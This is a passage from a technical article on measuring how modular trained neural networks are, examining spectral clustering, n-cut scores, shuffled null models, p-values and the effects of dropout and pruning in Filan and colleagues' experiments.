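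The upper bound gives very little information about the networks in these experiments. Since φ can never exceed 1, the bound rules something out only when it is below 1. At k = 12, k² is 144, so even if the unknown constant were only 1, λ₁₂ would have to be below 1/20,736. Lee and colleagues obtained a much tighter bound by allowing more eigenvalues than groups. In their bound, ρ(k) is at most a constant times √(λ_2k log k). For 12 groups, this depends on the 24th eigenvalue, and with a constant of 1 it would be informative when that eigenvalue was below about 0.4. The lower bound is more useful in practice because it has no unknown constant. If λ₁₂ is 0.6, for example, then in any division into 12 groups at least one group sends out 30% or more of its weight.

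Another gap between the theorem and practice is that the proof divides the points with a random geometric method, while Filan and colleagues use k-means. Lee and colleagues left open whether k-means could be analyzed in the same way. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) recommends von Luxburg's standard tutorial as an overview but warns that some of the tutorial's claims about provable approximation quality are incorrect.

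Filan and colleagues define a network's n-cut as the score of the division the algorithm returns, which may not be the best one. They treat trained and shuffled networks identically, which reduces the risk of bias. But the comparison would still be biased if the algorithm came closer to the best division on one kind of network than on the other.

### Solvers and restarts

Finding the eigenvectors is one of two parts of the computation that can go wrong independently. Computing all 1,818 would be wasteful, so the software uses an iterative solver that finds only the few with the smallest eigenvalues. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used LOBPCG and the 2021 paper used ARPACK, both available in the widely used Python library scikit-learn. The two solvers would give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but an iterative solver stops when its answer seems close enough, and individual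 eigenvectors are hard to compute accurately when their eigenvalues are close together. Both papers thank Andrei Knyazev, who developed LOBPCG, for help debugging scikit-learn's spectral clustering.

The other part is k-means, which can produce a poor grouping if its starting centers are badly placed. The usual remedy is to run it from several random starts and keep the tightest grouping, as measured by distances between points in the embedding. That grouping may not have the lowest n-cut. Filan and colleagues used the default of 10 starts for most networks but raised it to 100 for the large ImageNet models, where they found the clustering less stable, probably because of the models' size.

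In the 2020 preprint, the n-cuts of the shuffled copies of some unpruned networks formed two separate peaks or a long tail of high values, which may be a sign of such instability. The preprint does not explain this pattern, but an algorithm that sometimes finds a worse kind of split would produce it. Recomputing the n-cuts for a few of these networks with another solver and many more starts would show whether the pattern comes from the networks or from the software.

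### Choosing k

The algorithm does not determine how many groups to look for. Practitioners often choose the number by looking for a large jump between consecutive eigenvalues. If λ_k is small and λ_(k+1) is much larger, the graph probably has k natural groups. Lee and colleagues proved a result that supports this method, though their condition compares λ_2k with λ_4k. The original toy network has eigenvalues of 0, 0.18, 1, 1, 1.82 and 2, and the jump after the second correctly indicates two groups.

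Filan and colleagues instead fixed k in advance for all networks. In 2020 they used 4. They reasoned that this avoided an overly simple division and required little computation, and that a network with more clusters should also look clusterable at 4. In 2021 they used 12. They also tried other values on pruned MLPs trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table shows average n-cuts for networks trained without dropout, and how many networks scored lower than all of their own shuffled copies.

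| k | k − 1 | MNIST, trained | MNIST, shuffled | Lower than all shuffles | Fashion, trained | Fashion, shuffled | Lower than all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0 of 10 | 0.319 | 0.313 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 | 1.880 | 1.992 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 6 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 10 of 10 | 4.351 | 4.613 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 10 of 10 | 6.975 | 7.257 | 9 of 10 |
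| 12 | 11 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 | 8.687 | 9.032 | 5 of 5 |

The conclusion hardly depends on the number of groups, k, once k is at least 4. It varies even less with dropout, where all ten networks on each dataset score better than all their shuffles at k = 4, 7 and 10. The gap between trained and shuffled networks grows with k, but much of that growth comes from adding more terms to the sum. Divided by k, the MNIST gap is about one percentage point at 4 groups and between two and three at 7, 10 and 12.

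The rows are not perfectly comparable. The 12-group networks had 50 shuffled copies each and the others had 320, and beating all 320 is harder. The figures for 2 to 10 groups also match those in the 2020 preprint exactly, so the 2021 paper appears to have reused them. If so, they come from the older solver, and the agreement between rows is slightly better evidence than a single set of runs would be.

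### Why two groups are different

The effect disappears at k = 2. Trained and shuffled networks both scored between 0.31 and 0.33, and no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network scored better than all its shuffles, with or without dropout. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any k that is neither too small nor comparable to the number of neurons, but they do not explain why 2 is too small.

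The likely reason is that the best two-way split separates early layers from late ones. This is an inference from the layer widths, and confirming it would require checking which neurons the two groups contain. If weights have the same average size in every layer, a layer's total weight is proportional to its number of connections. Splitting the standard MLP between its first and second hidden layers then leaves 65,536 connections between the two sides. The early side, with the pixels and the first hidden layer, has a volume of 466,944, and the late side has a volume of 332,800. The n-cut is 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.34, very close to the observed scores.

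Shuffling the weights within each layer can't change this number, because the score of a split between layers depends only on each layer's total weight, which stays the same. A trained network and its shuffled copies would therefore get the same score. A lengthwise split, like the one between the lanes of the toy network, could give them different scores, but the algorithm would choose it only if it scored below 0.34. That would require about 83% of each half's connection weight to stay inside that half. The trained networks are far less separated than this, since at k = 4, half of a typical group's connection weight goes to other groups.

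We can check this reasoning against the untrained networks. Suppose the algorithm first splits an untrained MLP by depth in the same place, then divides each side at random until there are k groups. Edges that stay within a side account for 86% of the volume on the early side and 80% on the late side. The n-cut is then k − 0.86 − 0.80, or k − 1.66, instead of the usual k − 1. This predicts 10.34 for 12 groups, where Filan and colleagues measured 10.2 to 10.4, and 2.34 for 4 groups, where their preprint reports 2.3 to 2.45. The small CNN has three equally wide layers, so splitting it by depth would score 1.33, as in the toy network, which is worse than a random split. The CNN should therefore gain nothing from depth, and its untrained score is close to 11.

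If this is right, an MLP's n-cut at k = 12 also depends partly on its depth. Two networks with different layer widths would differ in absolute clusterability even before training.

The preprint also reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, which were shrunk and converted to grayscale. At k = 2, nine of the ten networks trained on it without dropout scored better than all their shuffles. At k = 4 only one did, the reverse of the pattern in the other two datasets. The average difference at k = 2 was tiny, 0.306 against 0.313, but a split made purely by layer would have produced none. The algorithm must therefore be moving at least some neurons across the border between layers, depending on how the weights are arranged. It must also be doing this in the MNIST networks trained with dropout, which scored slightly worse than their shuffles, at 0.332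 against 0.323. The depth explanation accounts for the general level of the scores at k = 2 but not for these small gaps.

### Comparing scores across k, and Newman's Q

The dependence on k is a drawback when deciding how many parts a network has. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a 2022 post from a training program for alignment researchers, illustrates this with a deck of cards in which two cards are connected if they share a suit or a face value. Each card has 12 edges within its suit and 3 to other suits. Dividing the deck into 4 suits gives an n-cut of 4 × 3/15 = 0.8 (the post gives 0.2, which is the share for a single suit), and dividing it into 13 face values gives 13 × 12/15 = 10.4. Dividing it into two piles of two suits gives only 0.27, and leaving it whole gives 0. A commenter suggested dividing the n-cut by k, as in the stub-picking interpretation. This makes the scores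 easier to read but still favors coarse divisions, because the two piles get 0.13 and the four suits 0.20. The post proposes trusting those values of k for which a single division is best. That works for the deck, where ties are common, but exact ties almost never occur in a graph with real-valued weights, so nearly every k would pass.

Newman's modularity Q, which Clune and colleagues used in their evolution experiments, avoids some of this. For a weighted graph, Q is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected at random, given each node's degree. A random division scores about 0 whatever the number of groups, so a researcher can choose the k that gives the highest Q. A positive score means that groups contain more edge weight than expected at random, whereas an n-cut of 8.9 has no such immediate meaning. For the lanes of the toy network, Q is 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. Small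 fragments also affect Q much less, because it weights groups by their volume, while the n-cut counts a tiny group as much as a huge one. However, Q's random baseline is a poor fit for neural networks because it allows edges between any two neurons, including neurons in the same layer or in layers far apart. With weights of equal average size, splitting the standard MLP between its first and second hidden layers gives a Q of 0.32, although the network has learned nothing and the split reflects only its layers. Switching to Q would therefore make scores easier to interpret, but a researcher would still have to compare each network with shuffled copies that keep its layers intact.

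## Building the shuffled baseline and testing against it

A graph with no real communities can still score as modular. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) demonstrated this with random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. One of its examples has 200 nodes and a 2% chance of a link between any two. If we divide it at random into seven equal groups, each group has about 8 internal links. If we search for the best division into seven, each group typically has about 36. That corresponds to an n-cut of about 2.6, compared with 6 for the random division. The search finds a lower n-cut because there are so many ways to divide the graph that some happen to keep many links inside groups.

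Guimerà and colleagues concluded that researchers should always compare a network's modularity with that of a random graph. They also found that sparser random graphs are more modular, which matters for pruned networks. The shuffled copies of a pruned MLP score about a point lower than an untrained MLP, even though shuffling destroys any arrangement that training produced. Uneven weights have much the same effect as missing ones, because cutting an edge with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the total weight cut.

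### Three comparisons

Filan and colleagues compare their trained networks with three kinds of network, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Compared with | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | The architecture | Did training and pruning lower the n-cut? |
| Full shuffles, which permute all the weights within each layer | Each layer's set of weights, including the zeros | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their sizes? |
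| Topology-preserving shuffles, which permute only the nonzero weights within each layer | The set of weights, and which neurons are connected | Given the connections that survived pruning, does it matter which of them are strong? |

The comparison with untrained networks is the weakest of these tests, because a pruned network's shuffled copies would also pass it. The full shuffle is the main test in both the 2020 preprint and the 2021 paper, and "relative clusterability" always refers to it. The topology-preserving shuffle is useful only after pruning, because an unpruned network has almost no weights that are exactly zero, so the two shuffles are practically the same.

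### Making the copies

When Filan and colleagues shuffle an MLP, a weight from the top-left pixel may end up connecting any pixel to any neuron in the first hidden layer, but it never moves to another layer.

Each shuffled copy has to be clustered afresh, because a fair test compares the trained network's division with the best one the algorithm can find in the shuffled graph. Reusing the trained network's groups on the shuffled weights would have made each copy score about as badly as a random division, and nearly any network would have scored better than that.

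For a CNN, Filan and colleagues build the graph first and then shuffle the edges between each pair of adjacent layers. This is equivalent to keeping every two-dimensional filter slice intact and changing which two channels it connects. Shuffling the individual weights instead would have made the test much easier to pass. Each edge in the small CNN is the sum of nine absolute values, so mixing weights from different slices would average out the differences between strong and weak slices. The shuffled graphs would then have edges of nearly equal weight and high n-cuts, and a trained CNN could have a lower n-cut merely because its large weights tend to occur in the same slices.

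### The p-value

The shuffled copies define a null model, the family of random networks that stands for "chance" in the test. The p-value estimates how often a network from this family would score as low as the trained one. If r of the n shuffled copies have an n-cut as low as the trained network's or lower, then

p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network as one more arrangement of the same weights. If training had arranged the weights no differently from a random shuffle, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 networks, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(n + 1). Filan and colleagues cite a 2002 note by North, Curtis and Sham for their method, and the values Filan and colleagues published fit this formula.

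With 50 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/51, or 0.0196. If one shuffle does at least as well as the trained network, p rises to 2/51, or 0.039. The "p < 0.02" in the 2021 paper's tables therefore means that the network beat all 50 of its shuffles. The large ImageNet models had 100 shuffles each, so their minimum p is 1/101. The paper gives 0.01 for five of these models, which beat every shuffle, and 0.02 for Inception-V3, which lost to or tied with one.

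The test is one-sided, so a network that is unusually hard to divide into clusters gets a p-value near 1. This happened in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, where five of the ten pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffles.

A network can also pass by luck. If trained networks don't differ systematically from their shuffles, the chance that at least one of five beats all 50 of its shuffles is about 9%, so a result of "1 out of 5" is very weak evidence. A result of "5 out of 5" is much stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 345 million if the five tests are independent.

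The 2020 preprint used 320 shuffles, which should allow p-values as low as 1/321. But the p-values in its tables of individual networks are all 0.003, 0.034, 0.065, 0.097 and so on, which are 1/321, 11/321, 21/321 and 31/321. Values in between, such as 2/321 (0.006), never occur. The number of shuffles that beat the trained network seems always to have been a multiple of ten, as if the software had produced 32 distinct shuffles and counted each ten times. This is only inferred from the p-values, as the preprint does not mention it. If this is right, the smallest p-value these tables can support is 1/33, or 0.03, and beating "all 320" shuffles was easier than beating the 50 in the later paper. The tables came from a separate set of shuffles, so the results in the preprint's main text may not have the same problem.

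### The Z-score, and a worked case

The p-value has a minimum, so it is the same whether a network's n-cut is slightly below those of all its shuffles or far below them. Filan and colleagues therefore also compute a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the trained network's n-cut and the average n-cut of its shuffles. A negative score means that the trained network is more clusterable than its average shuffle.

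Take the standard MLP trained on MNIST with dropout and then pruned. Filan and colleagues trained five such networks, with an average n-cut of 8.350. Their shuffled copies averaged 9.247, with a standard deviation of 0.039. The Z-score is

(8.350 − 9.247)/0.039 ≈ −23

Each of the five networks has a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, so each has a p-value of 0.0196. Dividing the n-cuts by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups, which is 70% in the trained networks and 77% in the shuffled ones.

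If n-cuts followed a normal distribution, a Z-score of −23 would be practically impossible by chance. The preprint warns that the distribution may well not be normal, and 50 samples give almost no information about how far its tail extends. It is safer to treat the Z-score as a measure of distance from the shuffled networks' mean and use the p-value to judge significance.

The Z-score also doesn't measure how modular a network is, because it depends heavily on how much the shuffles vary. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against 4.185 ± 0.001 for its shuffles. That gives a Z-score of roughly −60, but the difference is only half a percentage point of a typical group's connection weight. ResNet-18 had an n-cut of 7.90, against 8.51 ± 0.28 for its shuffles. Its Z-score is only about −2, but the difference is ten times as large. The gap in n-cut divided by k is a better measure of how different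 a network is from its shuffles.

### The toy network's shuffles

The six-neuron toy network with two clear lanes is small enough that we can list every shuffle. Each layer has two weights of 1 and two of 0.1, and the two large weights can be placed among the four positions in six ways. With two layers, that makes 36 equally likely arrangements.

A layer keeps the lanes apart if its two large weights share no neuron, which happens in two of the six placements. Both layers do so in 2 × 2 = 4 of the 36 arrangements, so 1 shuffle in 9 still has two lanes and an n-cut of 0.18. The lanes may connect different neurons than before, but the graph has the same shape.

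Two other arrangements score 0.18. In these, both inputs connect strongly to one hidden neuron and both outputs connect strongly to the other, so the best split separates the early part of the network from the late part. The remaining 30 arrangements score between 0.23 and 1.04.

Of the 36 arrangements, 6 tie with the original and none beats it, so the p-value will settle at about 1/6, or 0.17, however many shuffles we draw. The toy network is clearly divided into two groups, but it can never reach significance because randomly placing so few weights often produces two groups as well. This almost never happens in a layer with tens of thousands of weights. The test therefore partly measures the size of the network, and a small network that fails it may still be strongly clustered.

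### Do the connections matter, or their strengths?

Pruning determines which connections survive, and those connections might form clusters regardless of their strengths. The topology-preserving shuffle tests this possibility. The 2021 paper plots the results for a few "representative networks" and concludes that the trained networks are more clusterable than topology-preserving shuffles, that topology-preserving shuffles are more clusterable than full shuffles, and that the difference between the two kinds of shuffle is much larger with dropout.

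The figures for every network in the preprint's appendix only partly support these conclusions. For each condition, the table gives averages over the ten pruned networks at k = 4 and the number of those networks that were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions.

| Dataset | Dropout | Trained | Full shuffles | Topology-preserving shuffles | Beat all full | Beat all topology-preserving |
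|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.000 | 2.042 | 2.068 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.840 | 2.037 | 1.905 | 10 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.880 | 1.993 | 1.943 | 10 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.726 | 2.015 | 1.794 | 10 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.060 | 2.003 | 2.020 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.840 | 1.996 | 1.871 | 9 | 2 |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all 40 networks scored lower than the average of their own topology-preserving shuffles. But only 23 scored lower than every one of those shuffles, and none of the Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout did. The average is also an easy baseline for those Fashion-MNIST networks to beat, because the scores of their topology-preserving shuffles vary widely, with standard deviations of up to 0.15, compared with about 0.02 for the full shuffles. If the algorithm found a poor division on a minority of the shuffles, their high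 scores would raise the average.

Topology-preserving shuffles were less clusterable than full shuffles in nine of the ten MNIST networks trained without dropout, contrary to the claim that they are more clusterable. Pruning had left these networks with connections that were slightly harder to divide into clusters than random ones, and the trained networks' entire advantage in clusterability came from where their large weights were.

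The third claim holds up well. Shuffling only the strengths of the connections shows that, with dropout, the pattern of connections accounts for about two thirds of the gap between trained networks and full shuffles on MNIST, and about three quarters on Fashion-MNIST. The rest depends on where the strengths are placed, and it stays between 0.06 and 0.07 in all four conditions on these two datasets. Dropout thus seems to make networks more clusterable mostly by changing which connections survive pruning.

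### What a shuffle destroys

A full shuffle preserves each layer's set of weights, and therefore its share of zeros and its total weight, but it destroys three other properties. The first is any similarity between the incoming weights of neurons in the same layer that use the same inputs. The second is any alignment between layers, where neurons that receive strong connections from one group also send strong connections to one group in the next layer. These two patterns would make a network modular in an interesting sense. But the shuffle also removes a third property, the variation in total weight between neurons. Some neurons in a trained network have much stronger connections overall than others, and shuffling gives all the neurons in a layer roughly the same total.

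A trained network could therefore have a lower n-cut than its shuffles because of uneven totals alone, without any groups of neurons that particularly favor one another. Suppose all eight weights in the toy network are equal. It then has no groups, and its best two-way split has an n-cut of 1.00. Now multiply the incoming weights of b1 by √10 and divide its outgoing weights by √10, and do the reverse to b2. The network still computes the same function, but its n-cut falls to 0.18, the same as for the two clear lanes. The inputs now connect mostly to b1 and the outputs mostly to b2, only because b1 has large incoming weights and b2 has large outgoing ones.

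We could do the same to a network with hundreds of hidden neurons, scaling half of them one way and half the other. Shuffling would spread the large weights over all the hidden neurons, so the shuffled copies would almost never score as low. The network would pass the test at any number of shuffles, even though its only structure was an arbitrary choice of scale. Normalizing the weights first would undo the scaling, but the main measurements probably used unnormalized weights. There is no evidence that training produces anything so lopsided, but beating every full shuffle does not rule it out.

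A more realistic source of uneven totals is the data. In MNIST, the pixels at the edge of the image are blank in every example. Training changes a pixel's weights in proportion to the pixel's value, so without a weight penalty the weights of these pixels stay at their small starting values. Pruning removes the smallest weights first, so it probably removes most of these. The surviving first-layer weights are then mostly on pixels near the center, while a full shuffle spreads them over the whole image. This difference between the trained network and its shuffles comes only from the blank edges of the images.

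It is unclear whether this difference raises or lowers the n-cut. A pixel with one or two weak connections adds almost nothing to the n-cut when it joins a group it is connected to, and several such pixels might split off as a fragment, which would lower the n-cut. But placing the same number of weights on fewer pixels makes the graph denser and harder to divide. Pixels that lose all their weights disappear from the trained network's graph but come back in the shuffled copies.

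Filan and colleagues' experiments partly address this objection. Networks that memorized images made of random pixels were also more clusterable than all their shuffles, and no pixel in those images is reliably blank, so blank margins can't be the whole explanation. But this evidence covers only the input layer, since memorizing random images could still give the hidden neurons uneven totals. The topology-preserving shuffle helps a little more because it keeps each neuron's number of connections, which controls for pixels that pruning has nearly cut off. It still redistributes the connection strengths, though.

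### Null models that keep each neuron's total

The standard answer to this problem in network science is the configuration model, a family of random networks in which every node keeps its number of connections and its total weight, but the connections are otherwise random. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021) describes it in an introduction for brain researchers. *The role of adjacency matrix degeneration in maximum entropy weighted network models* (2015) makes the general point that testing whether the nodes' totals alone explain some feature of a network requires a null model that holds those totals fixed.

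One way to apply the model is by formula. If k_i is the total weight of node i and w is the total weight of all edges, the expected weight between nodes i and j is

P_ij = k_i k_j / 2w

Newman's Q subtracts this expectation from each edge. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) calls this model naive because it uses only the totals, and says that what counts as "at random" depends on the research question. In the brain, randomly swapping connections creates many long-distance links, so *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) considers the model too lenient. For a neural network, a suitable version would apply the formula, or the swaps, to one layer of weights at a time.

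The other way is to generate random networks with the right totals, which is harder than it looks when the edges have weights. In *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, Rubinov and Sporns (2011) kept each node's number of connections and placed the original weights on them at random, but the nodes' totals then had almost no correlation with the original ones. They therefore assigned the weights to match the original totals closely. A topology-preserving shuffle also essentially places the weights at random, although in a pruned MLP the neurons with more connections will still tend to have larger totals.

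*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) compares several such methods on networks wired according to maps of brain connections. One method is meant to preserve each node's total weight by giving the largest weights to the edges between the strongest nodes, but the resulting totals had a correlation of only 0.88 with the originals. Another method searches for an arrangement of the weights that minimizes the squared differences from the original totals, and its correlation was 0.9998. It took about 0.3 seconds per network, but those networks had only 83 nodes, while the standard MLP has 1,818.

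A null model can also hold too much fixed. Of the toy network's 36 arrangements, only six give every neuron its original total, and they are the same six that score 0.18. Under a null model that preserves the totals, the network with two perfect lanes would therefore score the same as every shuffle. With only two neurons per layer, fixing the totals leaves almost nothing to vary. A layer of 256 by 256 weights leaves far more to vary, so the test would be informative there.

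Neither the 2020 preprint nor the 2021 paper reports a test of this kind. The closest thing to one is in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, where Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks by reinforcement learning to move around a grid, penalizing connections between distant neurons. They then looked for modules with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the division with the highest Q and so compares the trained weights with what the neurons' totals would predict. They did not use this formula to test whether a network is more modular than a set of random networks with the same totals.

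Soligo and colleagues also encountered the formula's limits. Input features connect to many neurons, and connections exist only between adjacent layers, so the standard algorithm produced modules that spanned too few layers. They had to treat the inputs separately and then merge modules using the correlations between the neurons' activations.

The missing experiment on Filan and colleagues' networks would be fairly simple. Researchers could shuffle the weights within each layer while roughly preserving each neuron's incoming and outgoing totals, then cluster the shuffled networks and compare n-cuts as before. If the trained networks still had lower n-cuts, the objection about uneven totals would be much weaker.

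### When the test misses real groups

The algorithm can also make the opposite error and miss groups that are too faint for it to find. Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, calculated where this happens for networks with two groups of equal size. Suppose a node has K connections on average, and more of them go to its own group than to the other. If all the weights are equal, this surplus must exceed √K, however large the network is. Below that, the method they analyzed does no better than guessing. If the weights follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the surplus must exceed √(2K).

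A neuron in the middle of the pruned MLP has about 51 connections. By this calculation, for the groups to be detectable, about 57% of those connections would have to stay within the neuron's own group if the weights were equal, and about 60% if they were exponentially distributed. These figures are only a rough guide, since the theory assumes two groups and no layers.

The difference arises because weights unrelated to the groups act as noise, and Radicchi and colleagues found that ignoring them makes the groups easier to detect. This could matter for pruned networks trained with dropout, where most of the clusterability seems to come from which connections survive. Setting every surviving weight to 1 before clustering might reveal groups that are hidden in the usual weight graph. It would also remove the rescaling problem from the graph itself, because multiplying a nonzero weight by a positive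 number never makes it zero. The choice of scale would still affect which weights pruning removes.

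## What dropout, pruning and weight penalties do in fully connected networks

Filan and colleagues trained the standard MLP on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with no regularization, dropout, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty. They trained five networks for each condition and tested unpruned and pruned networks, using 12 groups and 50 full shuffles.

The table gives average n-cuts on MNIST with and without dropout. In all four conditions, each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. The last column gives the gap as a share of a typical group's connection weight.

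| MNIST networks | Trained | Shuffled | Gap | Gap/12, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, no dropout | 10.024 | 10.165 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Unpruned, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Pruned, no dropout | 8.880 | 9.183 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Pruned, dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 | 0.90 | 7.5 |

### Pruning lowers the score, dropout widens the gap

Pruning has by far the larger effect on the score itself. In networks trained without dropout, it lowers the score by 1.14. But it also lowers the score of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so about 86% of the drop comes from sparsity alone. The remaining 0.16, which widens the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies from 0.14 to 0.30, reflects how the weights are arranged.

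Dropout barely changes the n-cut of unpruned networks (9.97 instead of 10.02), but it more than doubles the gap between them and their shuffled copies, mostly because the shuffled copies have a higher n-cut with dropout than without it. Dropout must therefore have changed the sizes of the weights so that a random arrangement of them is harder to divide, perhaps by making them more even. The trained networks reach about the same n-cut with this less favorable set of weights, so the arrangement of their weights contributes more.

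In pruned networks, dropout lowers the trained network's score by 0.53 and barely changes the scores of its shuffled copies. It adds about 0.6 to the gap between them, compared with 0.2 before pruning. Dropout and pruning together therefore widen the gap by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because many of the smallest weights in a network trained with dropout connect different groups, so pruning removes those connections first. This explanation fits the earlier finding from topology-preserving shuffles that most of the gap in dropout networks came from which connections survived pruning.

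*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* shows an equally clear effect of dropout on pruned networks. At 10 groups, dropout raised the gap from 0.26 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.28 to 0.88 on Fashion-MNIST. At 4 groups, the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout had essentially no overlap on a given dataset, either before or after pruning. Dropout lowered the pruned networks' test accuracy from 98.4% to 97.9% on MNIST and from 89.3% to 86.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Lower accuracy probably did not cause the lower n-cuts, because n-cut and accuracy were roughly unrelated among networks trained in the same way.

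### The exception: color photographs

The preprint's MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 images behaved differently. The table shows their average n-cuts after pruning and how many of the ten networks in each condition had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled versions.

| k | No dropout, trained | No dropout, shuffled | Lower than all shuffles | Dropout, trained | Dropout, shuffled | Lower than all shuffles |
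|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 1 of 10 | 4.37 | 4.62 | 9 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.33 | 7.30 | 2 of 10 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 10 of 10 |

Without dropout, the average network was slightly less clusterable than its shuffled copies at every k in the table. At k = 4 groups, half of the networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, so training had made these networks unusually hard to divide.

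Dropout reversed the result at a fairly low rate. It removed half the activations in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks at each training step, but the CIFAR-10 networks failed to learn at that rate, so the researchers lowered it to 20%. They also spread the pruning over 40 passes through the data instead of 20 to improve accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers. Without dropout, they got 65% of the training images right but only 41.5% of the test images, so they had overfitted badly. With dropout, the figures were 42.7% and 42.2%. Overfitting does not seem to explain the missing clusters, because networks that memorized random images, an extreme case of overfitting, were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The n-cuts also varied much more on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.14 at 4 groups compared with 0.035 on MNIST, so the average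 describes the individual networks less well.

Training and pruning reliably made MLPs more clusterable than chance on two easy datasets, but on a harder dataset they did so reliably only with dropout.

### Why the effect of dropout was unexpected

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that networks trained with dropout divide more clearly into groups of neurons than networks trained without it. The paper also explains why one might expect the opposite. A neuron trained with dropout can't rely on any single input, because that input may be missing at the next step, so it should spread its weight over many neurons in the previous layer. This should blur the borders between groups.

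Richard Lange, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording made the same prediction in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* and were also wrong. They trained 270 small MLPs on MNIST, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and discarded 21 that got less than 80% of the test images right. The networks covered 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%, nine strengths of L2 penalty and seven of L1 penalty. The researchers measured how similar the neurons in a layer were in function, for instance by how strongly their activations varied together, and looked for the division of the layer into groups with the highest modularity score Q. They did not prune the networks or cluster their weight graphs.

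Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did. The effect was strongest in the first hidden layer and for measures based on how neurons respond to inputs. The number of clusters hardly changed, so Q must have risen because neurons in the same cluster became more alike relative to neurons in other clusters. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout turns the neurons in each cluster into near-copies of one another. If dropout removes one copy, the others still pass on much the same information.

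Copies of a neuron reduce the noise that dropout adds to the next layer's input. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 1 from some feature of the image, and training uses a dropout rate of 50%. The usual form of dropout doubles the surviving activations to keep the average the same. If one neuron supplies the whole input, the receiving neuron gets either 0 or 2, and the variance is 1. If four copies each supply a quarter of it, the average is still 1 but the variance falls to 0.25. Spreading the weight therefore helps, as the original prediction assumed, but only across neurons that carry the same information. Spreading it over four unrelated neurons would change what the receiving neuron computes.

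Copies of a neuron could also explain the clusters in the weight graph. Copies need similar incoming weights, so they share strong connections to the same neurons in the previous layer. Training also encourages neurons in the next layer that use one copy to use the others. The copies then have strong connections to the same neurons on both sides, a kind of pattern that lowers the n-cut and that a full shuffle destroys. Copies also have similar weights in the same positions, so pruning would tend to keep or remove those weights together.

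Lange and his co-workers suggested that redundancy may explain Filan and colleagues' result, but did not test this on weight graphs. If they are right, the large gap in dropout networks is weak evidence of a division of labor. They write in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* that the rise in Q "has little to do with the common-sense definition of a 'module.'" Twelve groups of near-copies might still do different jobs, but dropout would have widened the gap by making the neurons within each group more alike, not by making the jobs more separate.

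An informal post on the forum LessWrong, *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, offers a different account, in which dropout keeps modules distinct. Without dropout, the optimizer can add connections between modules whenever they improve performance slightly. Dropout creates pressure for redundancy, which the writer argues leaves less room for such connections. This argument needs a further reason why redundancy would reduce connections between modules in particular, and an experiment with noisy neurons helps to supply one.

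### Noise that grows with activity

In December 2025, Qian and colleagues reported that a network can become modular during training if its neurons have the right kind of noise. Their fully connected network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs. The ideal solution is four separate channels, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later.

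During training, they added random noise to each neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h|^α. When α = 0, the variance is the same at every level of activation. When α = 1, which they call Poisson noise, the variance is proportional to the size of the activation, roughly as in many biological neurons. When α = 2, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the size of the activation.

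In each layer's similarity graph, four cleanly separated channels should give four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump. Networks trained with α = 1 or α = 2 showed this pattern clearly, but networks trained with α = 0 or without noise did not.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. Noise in hidden neuron j reaches output i through the weight W_ij, and on average it adds

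σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α

to the loss, where σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the activations drop out and only the sum of squared weights remains, so constant noise acts exactly like an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. With a larger α, a connection is costly if it is strong and comes from a highly active neuron.

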